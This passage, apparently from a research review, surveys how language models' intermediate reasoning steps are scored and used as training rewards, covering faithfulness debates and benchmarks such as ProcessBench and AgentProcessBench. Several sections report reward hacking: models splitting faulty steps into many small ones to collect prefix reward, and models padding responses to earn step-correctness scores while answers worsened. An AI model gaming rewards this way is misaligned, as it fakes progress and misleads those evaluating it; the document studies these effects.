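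Neither formula includes the answer, so v can't be calculated from these scores and final-answer accuracy alone. At 23 operations, 42.4 percent of the iGSM traces were valid and 58.0 percent of the answers were right. Those percentages are compatible with any v from 0.4 to 42.4 percent. The actual value, 39.7 percent, is known only because Puduppully and colleagues published all four counts.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to treating the text before an answer as a record of reasoning in the first place. In their view, this text may help simply because it changes which answer the model is likely to write next. They compare it to an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and PA is the added text, the addition is useful whenever

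P(correct answer | T + PA) > P(correct answer | T),

and nothing in this condition requires PA to make sense to a person. Their main evidence is the success of swapped traces in the maze experiments. They also cite a study of question answering in which models fine-tuned on incorrect traces outperformed models fine-tuned on correct ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues worry about misplaced trust. They cite a study in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers therefore recommend checking the solution itself. This works well for a maze, where anyone can follow the path, but less well for a long sum, where checking the answer may mean repeating the whole computation.

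Their claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that some traces may be meaningful to a reader, but think users can't rely on this. They also exclude tool calls, which have real effects outside the model. The iGSM results limit the claim further. On problems with 20 operations, correct traces raised accuracy from 18 to 83 percent, while swapped traces did not raise it. Kambhampati is an author of the position paper and of the iGSM and maze studies, so these results don't come from a rival group.

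Both sides reject plausible but unchecked working as evidence, but they disagree about what a successful check establishes. Nwadike and colleagues treat a valid trace as direct support for a claim about reasoning ability, and imperfect faithfulness as a problem to measure and reduce. Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that the meaning of the steps explains the answer, even when the steps are correct. Validity is enough for someone who only needs correct working, such as an auditor recalculating a bill. Someone who wants to predict what the model will do on the next problem also needs to know whether it uses the steps it writes.

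Testing this requires changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. Nwadike and colleagues propose an "intervention faithfulness rate", the average share of such changes that alter the answer as expected. In the running example, a researcher could replace the 12 at step 3 with 13 and let the model continue. If the model answers 30, it used the altered value. If it answers 28, it may not have used the written value, or it may have corrected the error without saying so. A low rate can therefore reflect either unused steps or good error correction, and the answer alone can't distinguish them.

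## When the gold trace is not unique, not readable or not available

Most of the checks described so far rely on a program that can compute the correct steps and find the steps in the model's output. This isn't possible for many tasks, because there may be several correct traces, the output may be hard to parse, or there may be no program that can compute the correct steps.

### Several correct traces

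Suppose a model has to work out a bill for 3 soups at 4 dollars each and 2 pies at 9 dollars each, less a 5-dollar voucher. The gold trace gives the cost of the soups (12), the cost of the pies (18), the sum (30) and the discounted total (25). A model that starts with the pies makes no mistake, but its first line doesn't match the gold trace's, so its prefix accuracy is 0.

| Trace | Values written | Prefix accuracy | Intermediate accuracy | Any permitted order | Valid steps among those written |
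|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pies first | 18, 12, 30, 25 | 0/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Combined sum | 30, 25 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 2/2 |
| Wrong sum | 12, 18, 31, 26 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

The only trace with a wrong answer has the highest prefix accuracy. Part of the problem is that each line shows only the latest value. After two steps, a model has both 12 and 18 whichever it computed first. Comparing complete states would therefore raise the first trace's intermediate accuracy to 3/4, but its prefix accuracy would still be 0. The problem also gets worse quickly as the number of independent steps grows, since five steps can come in 120 orders.

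Researchers can make the gold trace unique by prescribing the order of the steps in the prompt. In ProcBench's letter-deletion task, the model has to delete c and then u from "hchouumkd". If it deletes u first and then c, its string matches the gold string after the second step and can match after every later step, but its prefix accuracy is 0 because the first step is wrong. This score is fair in this task because Fujisawa and colleagues want to measure whether the model follows instructions.

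If the steps can come in more than one order, a scorer can count a step when it is correct and comes after every step it depends on. The checkers for LogiNumSynth and iGSM accept alternative routes in roughly this way. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that matching against a graph may not work for commonsense reasoning or complex mathematics, where a solution has no obvious graph. Even in the bill example, a strict version of the dependency rule gives the combined sum no credit, because the 12 and 18 it depends on never appear.

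Checking steps against rules, instead of matching their values, can also handle shorter solution routes. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates written reasoning into a formal language and checks each step against a small library of permitted inferences. On school mathematics solutions, about 10 percent of its error reports were false alarms, and it missed about 10 percent of the errors. The small library keeps the checks manageable but limits the kinds of reasoning they cover. A rule check can also approve steps that achieve nothing, such as pointless but legal moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

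Everyday procedures have no complete set of rules to check an answer against. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the steps of 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow and asked models to restore the order. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, matched the reference order for 63.0 percent of the procedures. Its success rate fell from 86.8 percent on two-step procedures to 33.1 percent on those with nine or more steps. A similarity score based on edit distance fell only from 86.8 to 76.6, so its longer answers were often close to the reference. Some mismatches may be good plans, because people can often swap two actions without harm. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) also criticizes exact matching at each step for missing partly correct sequences.

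GPT-5.6-sol also wrote its own complete plans. A language-model judge that accepts other orders and step sizes found no critical failure in 92.1 percent of them. Writing a plan and restoring someone else's are different tasks, so the difference between this figure and 63.0 percent doesn't measure the penalty for harmless reordering.

The judge's accuracy is another source of uncertainty. In a test on 200 plans, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 82.5 percent of the time and passed 84.8 percent of the plans they considered sound. If it passed sound plans at that rate for every model, no model would be likely to score much above 85 percent. The judge therefore probably passes GPT-5.6-sol's plans more readily than it passed those in the test.

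### Reading steps from free text

Even when there is only one correct trace, a scorer has to find the model's values in its output. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the extraction rule can matter, even for a single number. Its prompts give three people's starting points, list gains, losses and transfers, and ask for one person's final total. The models have to reply with only that number.

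With a limit of 512 tokens, 18 models gave 1,080 answers to 60 questions. A rule that required exactly one whole number in the reply accepted 342 of them, or 31.7 percent. A rule that took the last whole number accepted 550, or 50.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0 of 60 answers correct under the first rule and all 60 under the second, while GPT-5.2 had 56 under both, so the rule determines which model seems better. The strict rule is a reasonable test of whether a model obeys the format, but it greatly understates how well Sonnet kept track of the points.

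Extraction matters much less when answers come from a short list of words. On questions about colours, locations, permissions and similar items, two parsers disagreed on only 7 of 3,240 answers. In one of these, the looser parser accepted "atattic" because it contains the correct answer, "attic".

The scorer also has to decide where each step ends. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a model's step size depends on the format of its training data. Suppose a model wrote the first five steps of Trace C in two paragraphs and the wrong subtraction in a third. Its prefix accuracy would be 2/3 if the scorer counted paragraphs and 5/6 if the scorer counted operations. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide written solutions into steps of more even size. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5 percent of the solutions, and the researchers removed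 any whose final answer had changed.

Numerical values also need a stated tolerance, because it greatly affected the prefixes that Panda and colleagues measured. The scorer must also define what counts as correct when a model omits steps. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step valid if it contains no error and coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. If a model writes 30 as the first line of the bill, the step is valid because it follows from the prices, but a strict marker could call it incoherent because the model never wrote the 12 and the 18.

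Some outputs contain no readable steps, and excluding them can bias the score because the remaining traces may not be typical. A model might write out its steps mainly on hard problems, or stop writing them out when it can no longer compute them correctly. Suppose a model shows its steps in 15.5 percent of its outputs, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did in the experiment by Panda and colleagues, and 90 percent of those traces are flawless. Without assumptions about the other outputs, the share of flawless traces among all outputs could be anywhere from 14 to 98 percent.

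### Asking for an earlier state

If a model doesn't show its states, a researcher can ask for them. Hou and colleagues created 20 sequences, each with five people and nine numbered slots. A target person's total changes three times by one point, always in the same direction. Four other slots change someone else's total, and two do nothing. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for the target person's total after each of the three changes. They limited each answer to 16 tokens, which leaves little room for working. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 for some of the models, and the average for all 18.

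| Model | After the first change | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 18 models | 53.3% | 36.4% | 30.0% |

Sonnet reached the token limit in every reply, so its zeros are weak evidence about its ability to track a total. Four other models reached the limit in most of their replies to these questions and a related set. Without these five models, the averages still fall from 66.2 to 48.5 to 40.4 percent, so cut-off replies don't explain the whole decline. Haiku, however, did better on the later states.

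The experiment does provide evidence against one shortcut, which is to compute only final totals. The total after the third change is also the person's final total, so a model using this shortcut would do best on the third question, but on average the models did worst on it. When asked for the total after the second change, models gave the total after the first change 47 times and the final total 19 times.

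But the answers to these questions don't show which states a model passed through in an earlier run. The whole list of changes is in the prompt, so the model can compute the requested total from the beginning. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the answers can't show whether the model kept a state or recomputed it.

The same applies to Trace B. If a researcher asks the model that wrote it for the value after step 3, without showing it the trace, the model may answer 12. It may have had that value while writing the trace, or calculated it only when asked. The question tests whether the model can produce the value now, which is useful to know but doesn't score the original trace.

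### Labelling the first error

For most written mathematics, no program can produce a gold trace, so people or models have to read the solution and mark its errors. ProcessBench tests how well models do this on 3,400 solutions, which twelve open models generated for problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The tested model must identify the earliest step that contains an error or state that there is none. Errors include false calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications.

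In one example, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° in its second step. The label is the third step, which equates cos θ with cos(180° − θ) without changing the sign. The remaining two steps follow from this error and lead to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

That label is enough to calculate a prefix score. Two of the five steps come before the error, so the score is two fifths, and nobody has to decide how to mark the two steps after the error. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error to avoid that decision. The label isn't enough to calculate local step accuracy, which requires a label for each later step, or intermediate accuracy, which requires a gold trace.

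Even finding the first error is hard for people. At least three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution and could see the reference answer. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more experts, and they discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30 percent of the solutions. Among those kept, the first three experts agreed on 88 percent of the correct solutions but only 54 percent of the faulty ones. Counting the discarded solutions, the first three agreed on a little under half. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the solutions that are hardest to judge.

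The labels also show errors in 3.5 percent of the solutions that reached the right answer on school problems from the GSM8K collection, and in 51.8 percent of those on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. As with the iGSM word problems, the share may rise simply because harder problems lead to more faulty solutions. The discarded solutions make the exact percentages less certain.

Zheng and colleagues score a model separately on faulty and correct solutions. If E is the share of faulty solutions where it names the right step, and C is the share of correct solutions where it reports no error, then

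F1 = 2EC / (E + C).

A model that never reports an error has C = 1 and E = 0, so its F1 score is 0. The ordinary average of C and E would be 50 percent.

The best model in the original experiment was OpenAI's o1-mini, with an average F1 of 87.9 percent over the four subsets. That was still the highest score in a table in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026), where the paper's own 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.8. The table includes none of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, so current models can probably score higher than 87.9.

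### Errors that only later steps reveal

Anyone who labels the first error in a trace assumes that the error has a definite location. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that the first step that looks wrong may come after the one that caused the problem, because an early step can seem plausible until a later one shows that it was wrong. Their method, PRO, also checks whether each step supports the next, then compares several possible sources of the error.

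PRO's advantage over a method that checks only forwards depends on the task and the model. On the deepest version of a structured addition task, PRO scored 56.5 percent and the forward method scored 46.6 percent, but the two were about equal on the shallowest version. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the school problems in ProcessBench, PRO located only two more errors than the forward method among 207 faulty solutions.

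Later steps can also show that a step that looked wrong was not an error. A model may try an unpromising idea and then learn something useful from it, or drop it without affecting the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a checker without access to later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6 percent of cases. With those steps, the rate fell to 15.7 percent, largely because the checker stopped mistaking exploratory steps for errors.

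This complicates the case for prefix scores. They leave out everything after the first error, but a marker may have to read the rest of the trace to decide where that error is. This is less of a problem when the rules determine each step, as in the running example, because 16 − 4 = 13 is wrong whatever follows.

### Neutral steps in tool use

Exploration is even more common when a model uses tools. An agent may search for a document and find nothing, which neither advances the task nor harms it. *AgentProcessBench* therefore labels each step +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. It covers 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, in which five models answer questions, search the web, call software functions or serve customers.

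After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves to an independent subtask. Under this rule, Traces A and B would each have two correct steps followed by four incorrect ones, because B never acknowledges its mistake. Unlike local step accuracy, this rule penalizes inherited errors. It still lets an agent earn credit again after a correction, which a prefix score does not allow.

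Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. Both annotators saw suggested labels from three language models, which could have made them agree more often. When other annotators labelled 100 runs without suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84.1 percent of the steps, so the suggestions probably raised agreement only modestly, if at all.

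Besides step accuracy, which counts a judge's correct labels, the benchmark reports

first-error accuracy = runs with the same first error as the human labels / all runs.

A run also counts as a match under first-error accuracy if neither the model nor the humans find an error. Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking had the highest average step accuracy (81.6 percent) and first-error accuracy (65.8 percent). The first-error figure isn't comparable with an F1 score from ProcessBench. A judge that never reports an error would score 0 on F1, but its first-error accuracy would equal the share of runs without errors.

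Models found neutral steps the hardest to judge and often labelled them as correct. The value of a neutral step may depend on what happens later, such as whether the agent uses a document it has found. A prefix score also needs a rule for counting neutral steps. Suppose the labels for a run are +1, 0, 0, +1, −1, −1. The score is 4/6 if neutral steps count as correct, 2/6 if they earn nothing but don't end the prefix, and 1/6 if the first neutral step ends it. Counting them as correct would let an agent improve its score by repeating harmless searches before it makes a mistake.

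Stopping early can also inflate an agent's share of correct steps. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. An agent that takes two correct steps and quits scores 100 percent, while one that completes the task with eight correct steps and two neutral ones scores 80 percent. Prefix accuracy avoids this problem in ProcBench, but an open-ended task has no gold length to divide by. A researcher therefore needs to report task success and the number of steps along with the share of correct steps.

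### Making process scores comparable

For its process score to be comparable with others, a study has to define a step and give the exact scoring formula, including the denominator and the treatment of steps after an error. It also has to list the alternative orders and shortcuts it accepts and state how it handles rounding, corrections, omitted lines and neutral steps.

The study should also report the prompt, the output limit and the method for extracting values, and estimate how often that method fails. It should give the share of outputs the researchers could score and state whether the others count as failures. If people or models supplied the labels, readers need the labelers' instructions, their rate of agreement before any discussion, and the share of cases the researchers discarded.

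Two studies that report all of this may still have made different choices. Other researchers can recalculate one study's score under the other's rules only if they have the original outputs. Hou and colleagues released their models' responses and the scoring code, so anyone can apply a third extraction rule to the same 1,080 answers.

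## Whether rewarding correct steps in training improves final answers

Developers can also use a process score as a reward in training. This tests whether rewarding correct steps makes a model's steps more accurate, and whether it also makes the final answers more accurate. The steps can improve without the answers improving, because a model can learn to fix steps that never affected its answers.

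Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems, either by rewarding right answers or by having it imitate human-written steps. They measured answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step. Answer error was similar (23.5 percent with answer rewards and 22.3 percent with imitation), but trace error was 19.8 percent with answer rewards and 11.4 percent with imitation. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained separate models to score solutions, one using human labels for each step up to the first error and the other using final answers only. Each scorer then picked the best of many solutions to harder mathematics problems, and the one trained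 on steps picked right answers more often. Lightman and colleagues didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show whether rewarding correct steps helps a model write better solutions.

### Sparing the steps before the first error

Answer-only rewards penalize the correct lines of a failed attempt, such as the first five in Trace C. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that largely avoids this penalty. The model numbers its steps, and a second model, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, scores each one. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. The researchers chose this threshold because it worked best on ProcessBench.

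Each token in an attempt then receives a value:

- 1 if the attempt's answer is right,
- 0.5 if the answer is wrong but the token comes before the first error,
- 0 otherwise.

During training, the researchers subtract the average for the group of attempts from these values. If the model has already had instruction training, they also set any negative result for the correct early steps to zero.

The table gives the average accuracy on eight mathematics tests, in percent, with 16 attempts per question.

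| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| Answer only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Answer and average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Answer and share of steps before the first error | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Correct early steps spared | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The new method beat answer-only training by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The method in the fourth row comes close to using prefix accuracy as a reward, since a wrong attempt earns more the later its first error comes. But every token in the attempt gets the same reward, even those in wrong steps, and both base models did worse with this method than with answer-only training. These comparisons measure only the accuracy of final answers, so they support the second claim but don't test the first.

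Liu and colleagues also tried to show that failed attempts contain useful steps. For 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct steps of a failed attempt. However, it had 32 tries from each set of correct steps, or up to 1,024 per problem. A model with a 0.2 percent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 94 percent chance of failing 32 times in a row and an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries, even if the earlier steps don't help.

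The model could earn the first version of the reward without making progress. A step was whatever followed a label such as "Step 4", so the model learned to split one large faulty step into many small ones. More of its text then came before the first error and earned the reward. The researchers then stopped rewarding the last part of the correct text before the first error, over a length equal to that of the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy. The figures in the table are for the revised reward.

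### Rewarding predicted program states

When a program can compute the gold trace, training doesn't need a neural network to judge the steps. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, ran Python functions through an interpreter and turned the recorded traces into questions, such as which line runs next or what value a variable then has. The reward is

R = 2[(1 − α) × output + α × states],

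where "output" is 1 if the model predicts the function's output correctly and 0 otherwise, and "states" is the share of up to ten questions about the trace that it answers correctly. The researchers set α to 0.5, so the two parts count equally.

Copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B received the same preliminary training and were then trained with different rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on tests of output, variable states, execution path and input. In the input test, the model must find an input that produces a given output.

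| Reward | Output (CRUXEval) | Output (LiveCodeBench) | States | Path | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 83.5 | 81.0 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 84.3 |
| Output, next line and variables | 85.6 | 82.3 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Output and next line | 84.1 | 80.9 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 82.6 |
| Output and variables | 84.9 | 82.3 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 82.1 |

The full reward raised path accuracy by 21.6 points and state accuracy by 7.3, but output accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. StepCodeReasoner's reward for states also raised its state score more than its answer score. Accuracy on inputs fell by 3.3 points.

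The last two rows show that the link between step accuracy and answer accuracy can be weak. The model rewarded for predicting the next line was 20 points better at following the path than the model rewarded for variables, but slightly worse at predicting outputs.

Some of the improvement on states and paths may come from practice, since the test questions resemble those used in training. Tang and colleagues found better evidence of a broader benefit when they went on to train the models to write programs, using unit tests as the reward. The model that had earlier received the full reward averaged 57.1 percent on programming tests, compared with 54.9 percent for the model that had been rewarded only for outputs.

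### Rewarding claims in the right order

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOVERA*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, such as which route a camera took or in what order four actions happened. The model first writes a list of claims, for example the movements and turns along the route. A program derives the gold list from existing annotations of the video. If the gold list has M claims, the model's list has N, and their longest common subsequence has K, then

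step reward = 2K / (N + M),

total reward = 0.05 × format + 0.40 × answer + 0.45 × step reward + 0.10 × all correct.

The last term is 1 if both the answer and the whole trace are correct. The table gives the results on 1,000 test questions, in percent.

| Model | Right answer | Exact trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 39.9 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Trained with answer reward | 52.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
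| Trained with answer and step rewards | 55.8 | 24.5 | 22.9 |

Most of the improvement in traces came without a step reward. But both trained versions had first learned from 1,600 examples with gold traces, which may explain part of the improvement.

The step reward added 3.5 points to answer accuracy but only 0.7 points to the share of questions with both a right answer and an exact trace. On the 434 questions that both versions answered correctly, the step reward raised the number of exact traces from 208 to 229. Those 229 were all the right answers with exact traces from the version trained with step rewards, so it had no exact traces on the 124 questions that only it answered correctly. The step reward improved some traces and some answers, but largely on different questions. Partly better traces might still have helped with the 124.

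In a smaller experiment with 6,400 training examples, adding the step reward raised exact traces from 19.8 to 21.2 percent but left answer accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.9 percent with the reward and 51.2 without it. Compared with answer-only training, the full reward raised the overall score by 1.9 points on one other video test, lowered it by 2.7 on another and made no difference on two more. On the test where the score fell, Ma and colleagues found cases where the model split a single movement in two, answering "right, then left" instead of "left".

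A model can also earn some of this step credit without using the video. When the researchers replaced each video with one from another question of the same type, the version trained with step rewards still got both the answer and the trace right 13.8 percent of the time.

### One trace under three rewards

Trace A (8, 16, 13, 20, 40, 30) has its first error at step 3 and ends on the wrong answer. The method from *Save the Good Prefix* gives the first two lines 0.5 each and the other four 0. Suppose Traces A, B and C form a group and all lines are equally long. The average values of the three traces are 0.17, 1 and 0.42, so the group average is 0.53. Subtracting the group average gives the first two lines of Trace A a value of −0.03 each and the other four −0.53 each, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the lines from the error onwards. This calculation leaves out the stretch of withheld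 reward, which would probably cover both correct lines in such a short trace.

If the six operations are a program and the model gives the values in Trace A when asked for the state after each line, two of the six values are correct and the output is wrong. The ExecVerify reward is then 0 + 2/6, or 0.33 out of 2. Under the VideoVera formula, the longest common subsequence is 8, 16. The step reward is 4/12, and the total is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.33, or 0.20 out of 1. Both rewards apply to the whole response, so training treats the correct 16 and the incorrect 13 alike.

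All three methods favor Trace B over Trace C, although B contains more mistakes. *Save the Good Prefix* checks for errors only in attempts with wrong answers, so every line of B receives the full value of 1. The ExecVerify reward is 1.83 for B and 0.83 for C, and the VideoVera reward is 0.825 for B and 0.425 for C. Both formulas give B credit for its right answer and for the later states that match the gold trace.

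### Right answers with flawed steps

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, measured how often right answers came with flawed steps after training. Their model answers questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times. They trained a judge to label each step good or bad, using labels from a larger model, QwQ-32B. For each training question, they built a tree of possible steps and valued each step by the results further down its branch, plus 0.3 if the judge labeled it good. They then trained the model to prefer the better of two steps from the same point in the tree. A second version used the same trees without the judge, so the values depended only on the final answers.

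They tested both versions on 1,500 questions. The version trained with the judge gave 474 right answers, and 26.8 percent of those had a flawed intermediate step, leaving about 347 with none. The version trained on answers only gave 447 right answers, of which 40.3 percent had a flawed step, leaving about 267 with none. Both steps and answers were therefore better in the version trained with the judge, in contrast to the video experiment.

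The evidence about steps depends heavily on labels from one model, QwQ-32B. It labeled both the judge's training data and the test runs, under the same rules, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce steps that QwQ-32B labels as good. In a separate sample, Claude Opus 4.7's labels matched QwQ-32B's on 81 percent of all steps but only 56 percent of steps that contained reasoning alone. The rules also count a step as flawed if it only repeats earlier reasoning, so a flawed step may be redundant rather than wrong.

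The improvement in final answers may also be partly due to chance, because it disappeared and returned as the judge's label was given more weight. Across five full test sets, the share of exactly correct answers averaged 32.7 percent without the judge and 34.5 percent with the label weighted at 0.3. When Kim and colleagues raised the weight to 0.5, the average fell to 31.4 percent, below the version without the judge. At a weight of 1, it was 33.4 percent.

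### The effect of extra supervision

Step rewards usually add information too. The judge in *Save the Good Prefix* was trained on other data, ExecVerify checks up to ten more answers per program, and PRO-Step uses labels from a model several times larger than the one it trains. An improvement could therefore come from a better teacher or from more feedback per problem.

In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues controlled for the source of the labels by using one large scorer to label the same set of solutions either step by step or as a whole. Small scorers trained on the step labels still picked right answers more often than those trained on the whole-solution labels, so a better source of labels can't explain the difference.

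Uesato and colleagues found that a model's steps can also improve without step labels. They trained a scorer only on whether each solution reached the right answer, yet its judgments matched human step labels 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the answer labels. They suggest that recognizing a correct step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. Training a model against this scorer, instead of directly on right answers, reduced trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent and answer error from 16.6 to 13.8 percent.

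The trace error rates are rough estimates. The 12.4 percent could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 22.8 percent, depending on whether a mistake counts when one annotator finds it or only when both do. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

### Rewarding useful steps instead of correct ones

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, argue that correctness is the wrong target. A correct step may bring the solution no closer, while an incomplete or unusual one may contain the idea that solves the problem. They propose rewarding a prefix, meaning any opening part of a solution, for how much it raises the chance of success. If q(x, p) is the probability that a model solves problem x when it continues from prefix p, and q(x, ∅) is the probability when it starts from nothing, then

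prefix gain = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅).

For example, if a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts on its own and in six of eight from the prefix, the gain is 0.5. Subtracting the success rate without the prefix corrects for easy problems, which have a high success rate after almost any opening.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the dot product of (−2, 3) and (1, 2), which is −2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 4. A scorer based on correctness chose a long solution with a separate step that lists the vectors' components. That step is correct, but the components are already in the question, so a prefix that ends there probably has a gain close to zero. The solution later reached 4, then started again from the beginning.

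To estimate gain, the researchers had six small models continue from each prefix eight times. They used the results to train a scorer that ranks prefixes for the same problem, then tested it in three main ways. In the first test, the gain scorer chose among up to 128 complete solutions and was usually the most accurate scorer or close to it.

The second was a search in which a model writes several continuations, a scorer keeps the best, and the process repeats. With Llama 3.1 8B on 500 mathematics problems, widening the search from 4 to 100 candidates raised accuracy from 57.4 to 73.6 percent with the gain scorer. The same change lowered accuracy from 43.2 to 23.0 percent with the correctness scorer, because more candidates gave it more chances to pick a solution that looked correct but made no progress toward the answer.

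The third was reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the model's average accuracy on mathematics tests, in percent. "Estimated success" refers to a scorer that predicts how promising a prefix is, without comparing it with a fresh start.

| Step reward | With answer reward | Without answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.21 | – |
| Correctness | 53.55 | 47.89 |
| Estimated success | 49.22 | 48.78 |
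| Gain | 58.09 | 57.21 |

Models trained with only the gain reward did better than models trained with only the answer reward. Models trained only on step correctness or only on estimated success improved at first and then collapsed. They learned to write longer responses that earned high step scores while their answers got worse.

The correctness reward encourages this because it is the step's score minus 0.5, so every step that looks correct earns a positive reward, even if it repeats an earlier one. The gain reward is the change in the scorer's rating from one prefix to the next. These changes add up to the final rating minus the first, so splitting a step in two earns nothing extra. But the reward for estimated success also used changes between prefixes and still failed, so this property can't be the whole explanation, and the quality of the scorer probably matters too.

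The comparison also doesn't fairly test a gold trace. The correctness scorer learned from labels that another system had estimated automatically, by checking whether continuations from a step reached the right answer. A program that computes the correct states would give a much more reliable signal, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one. Their results cover only final answers, so they don't show whether rewarding gain makes steps more or less correct.

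In a prescribed computation, correctness and gain usually agree, because every correct step leaves less to do. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error. If it receives the first k of N steps already done correctly, the gain is

pᴺ⁻ᵏ − pᴺ.

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.95, completing the first 10 steps of a 20-step task correctly raises its chance of a correct final answer from 0.36 to 0.60, a gain of 0.24. An error in those steps lowers the chance to 0, a gain of −0.36. With p = 0.999, the same correct steps have a gain of only 0.01, because the model almost always reaches the correct answer when it starts from the beginning.

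The two measures can still disagree when errors cancel out. The first four lines of Trace B (8, 16, 13, 19) contain two mistakes, but a model that continues from 19 is as likely to reach 28 as one that continues from four correct lines. A reward based on gain would be the same for both prefixes.
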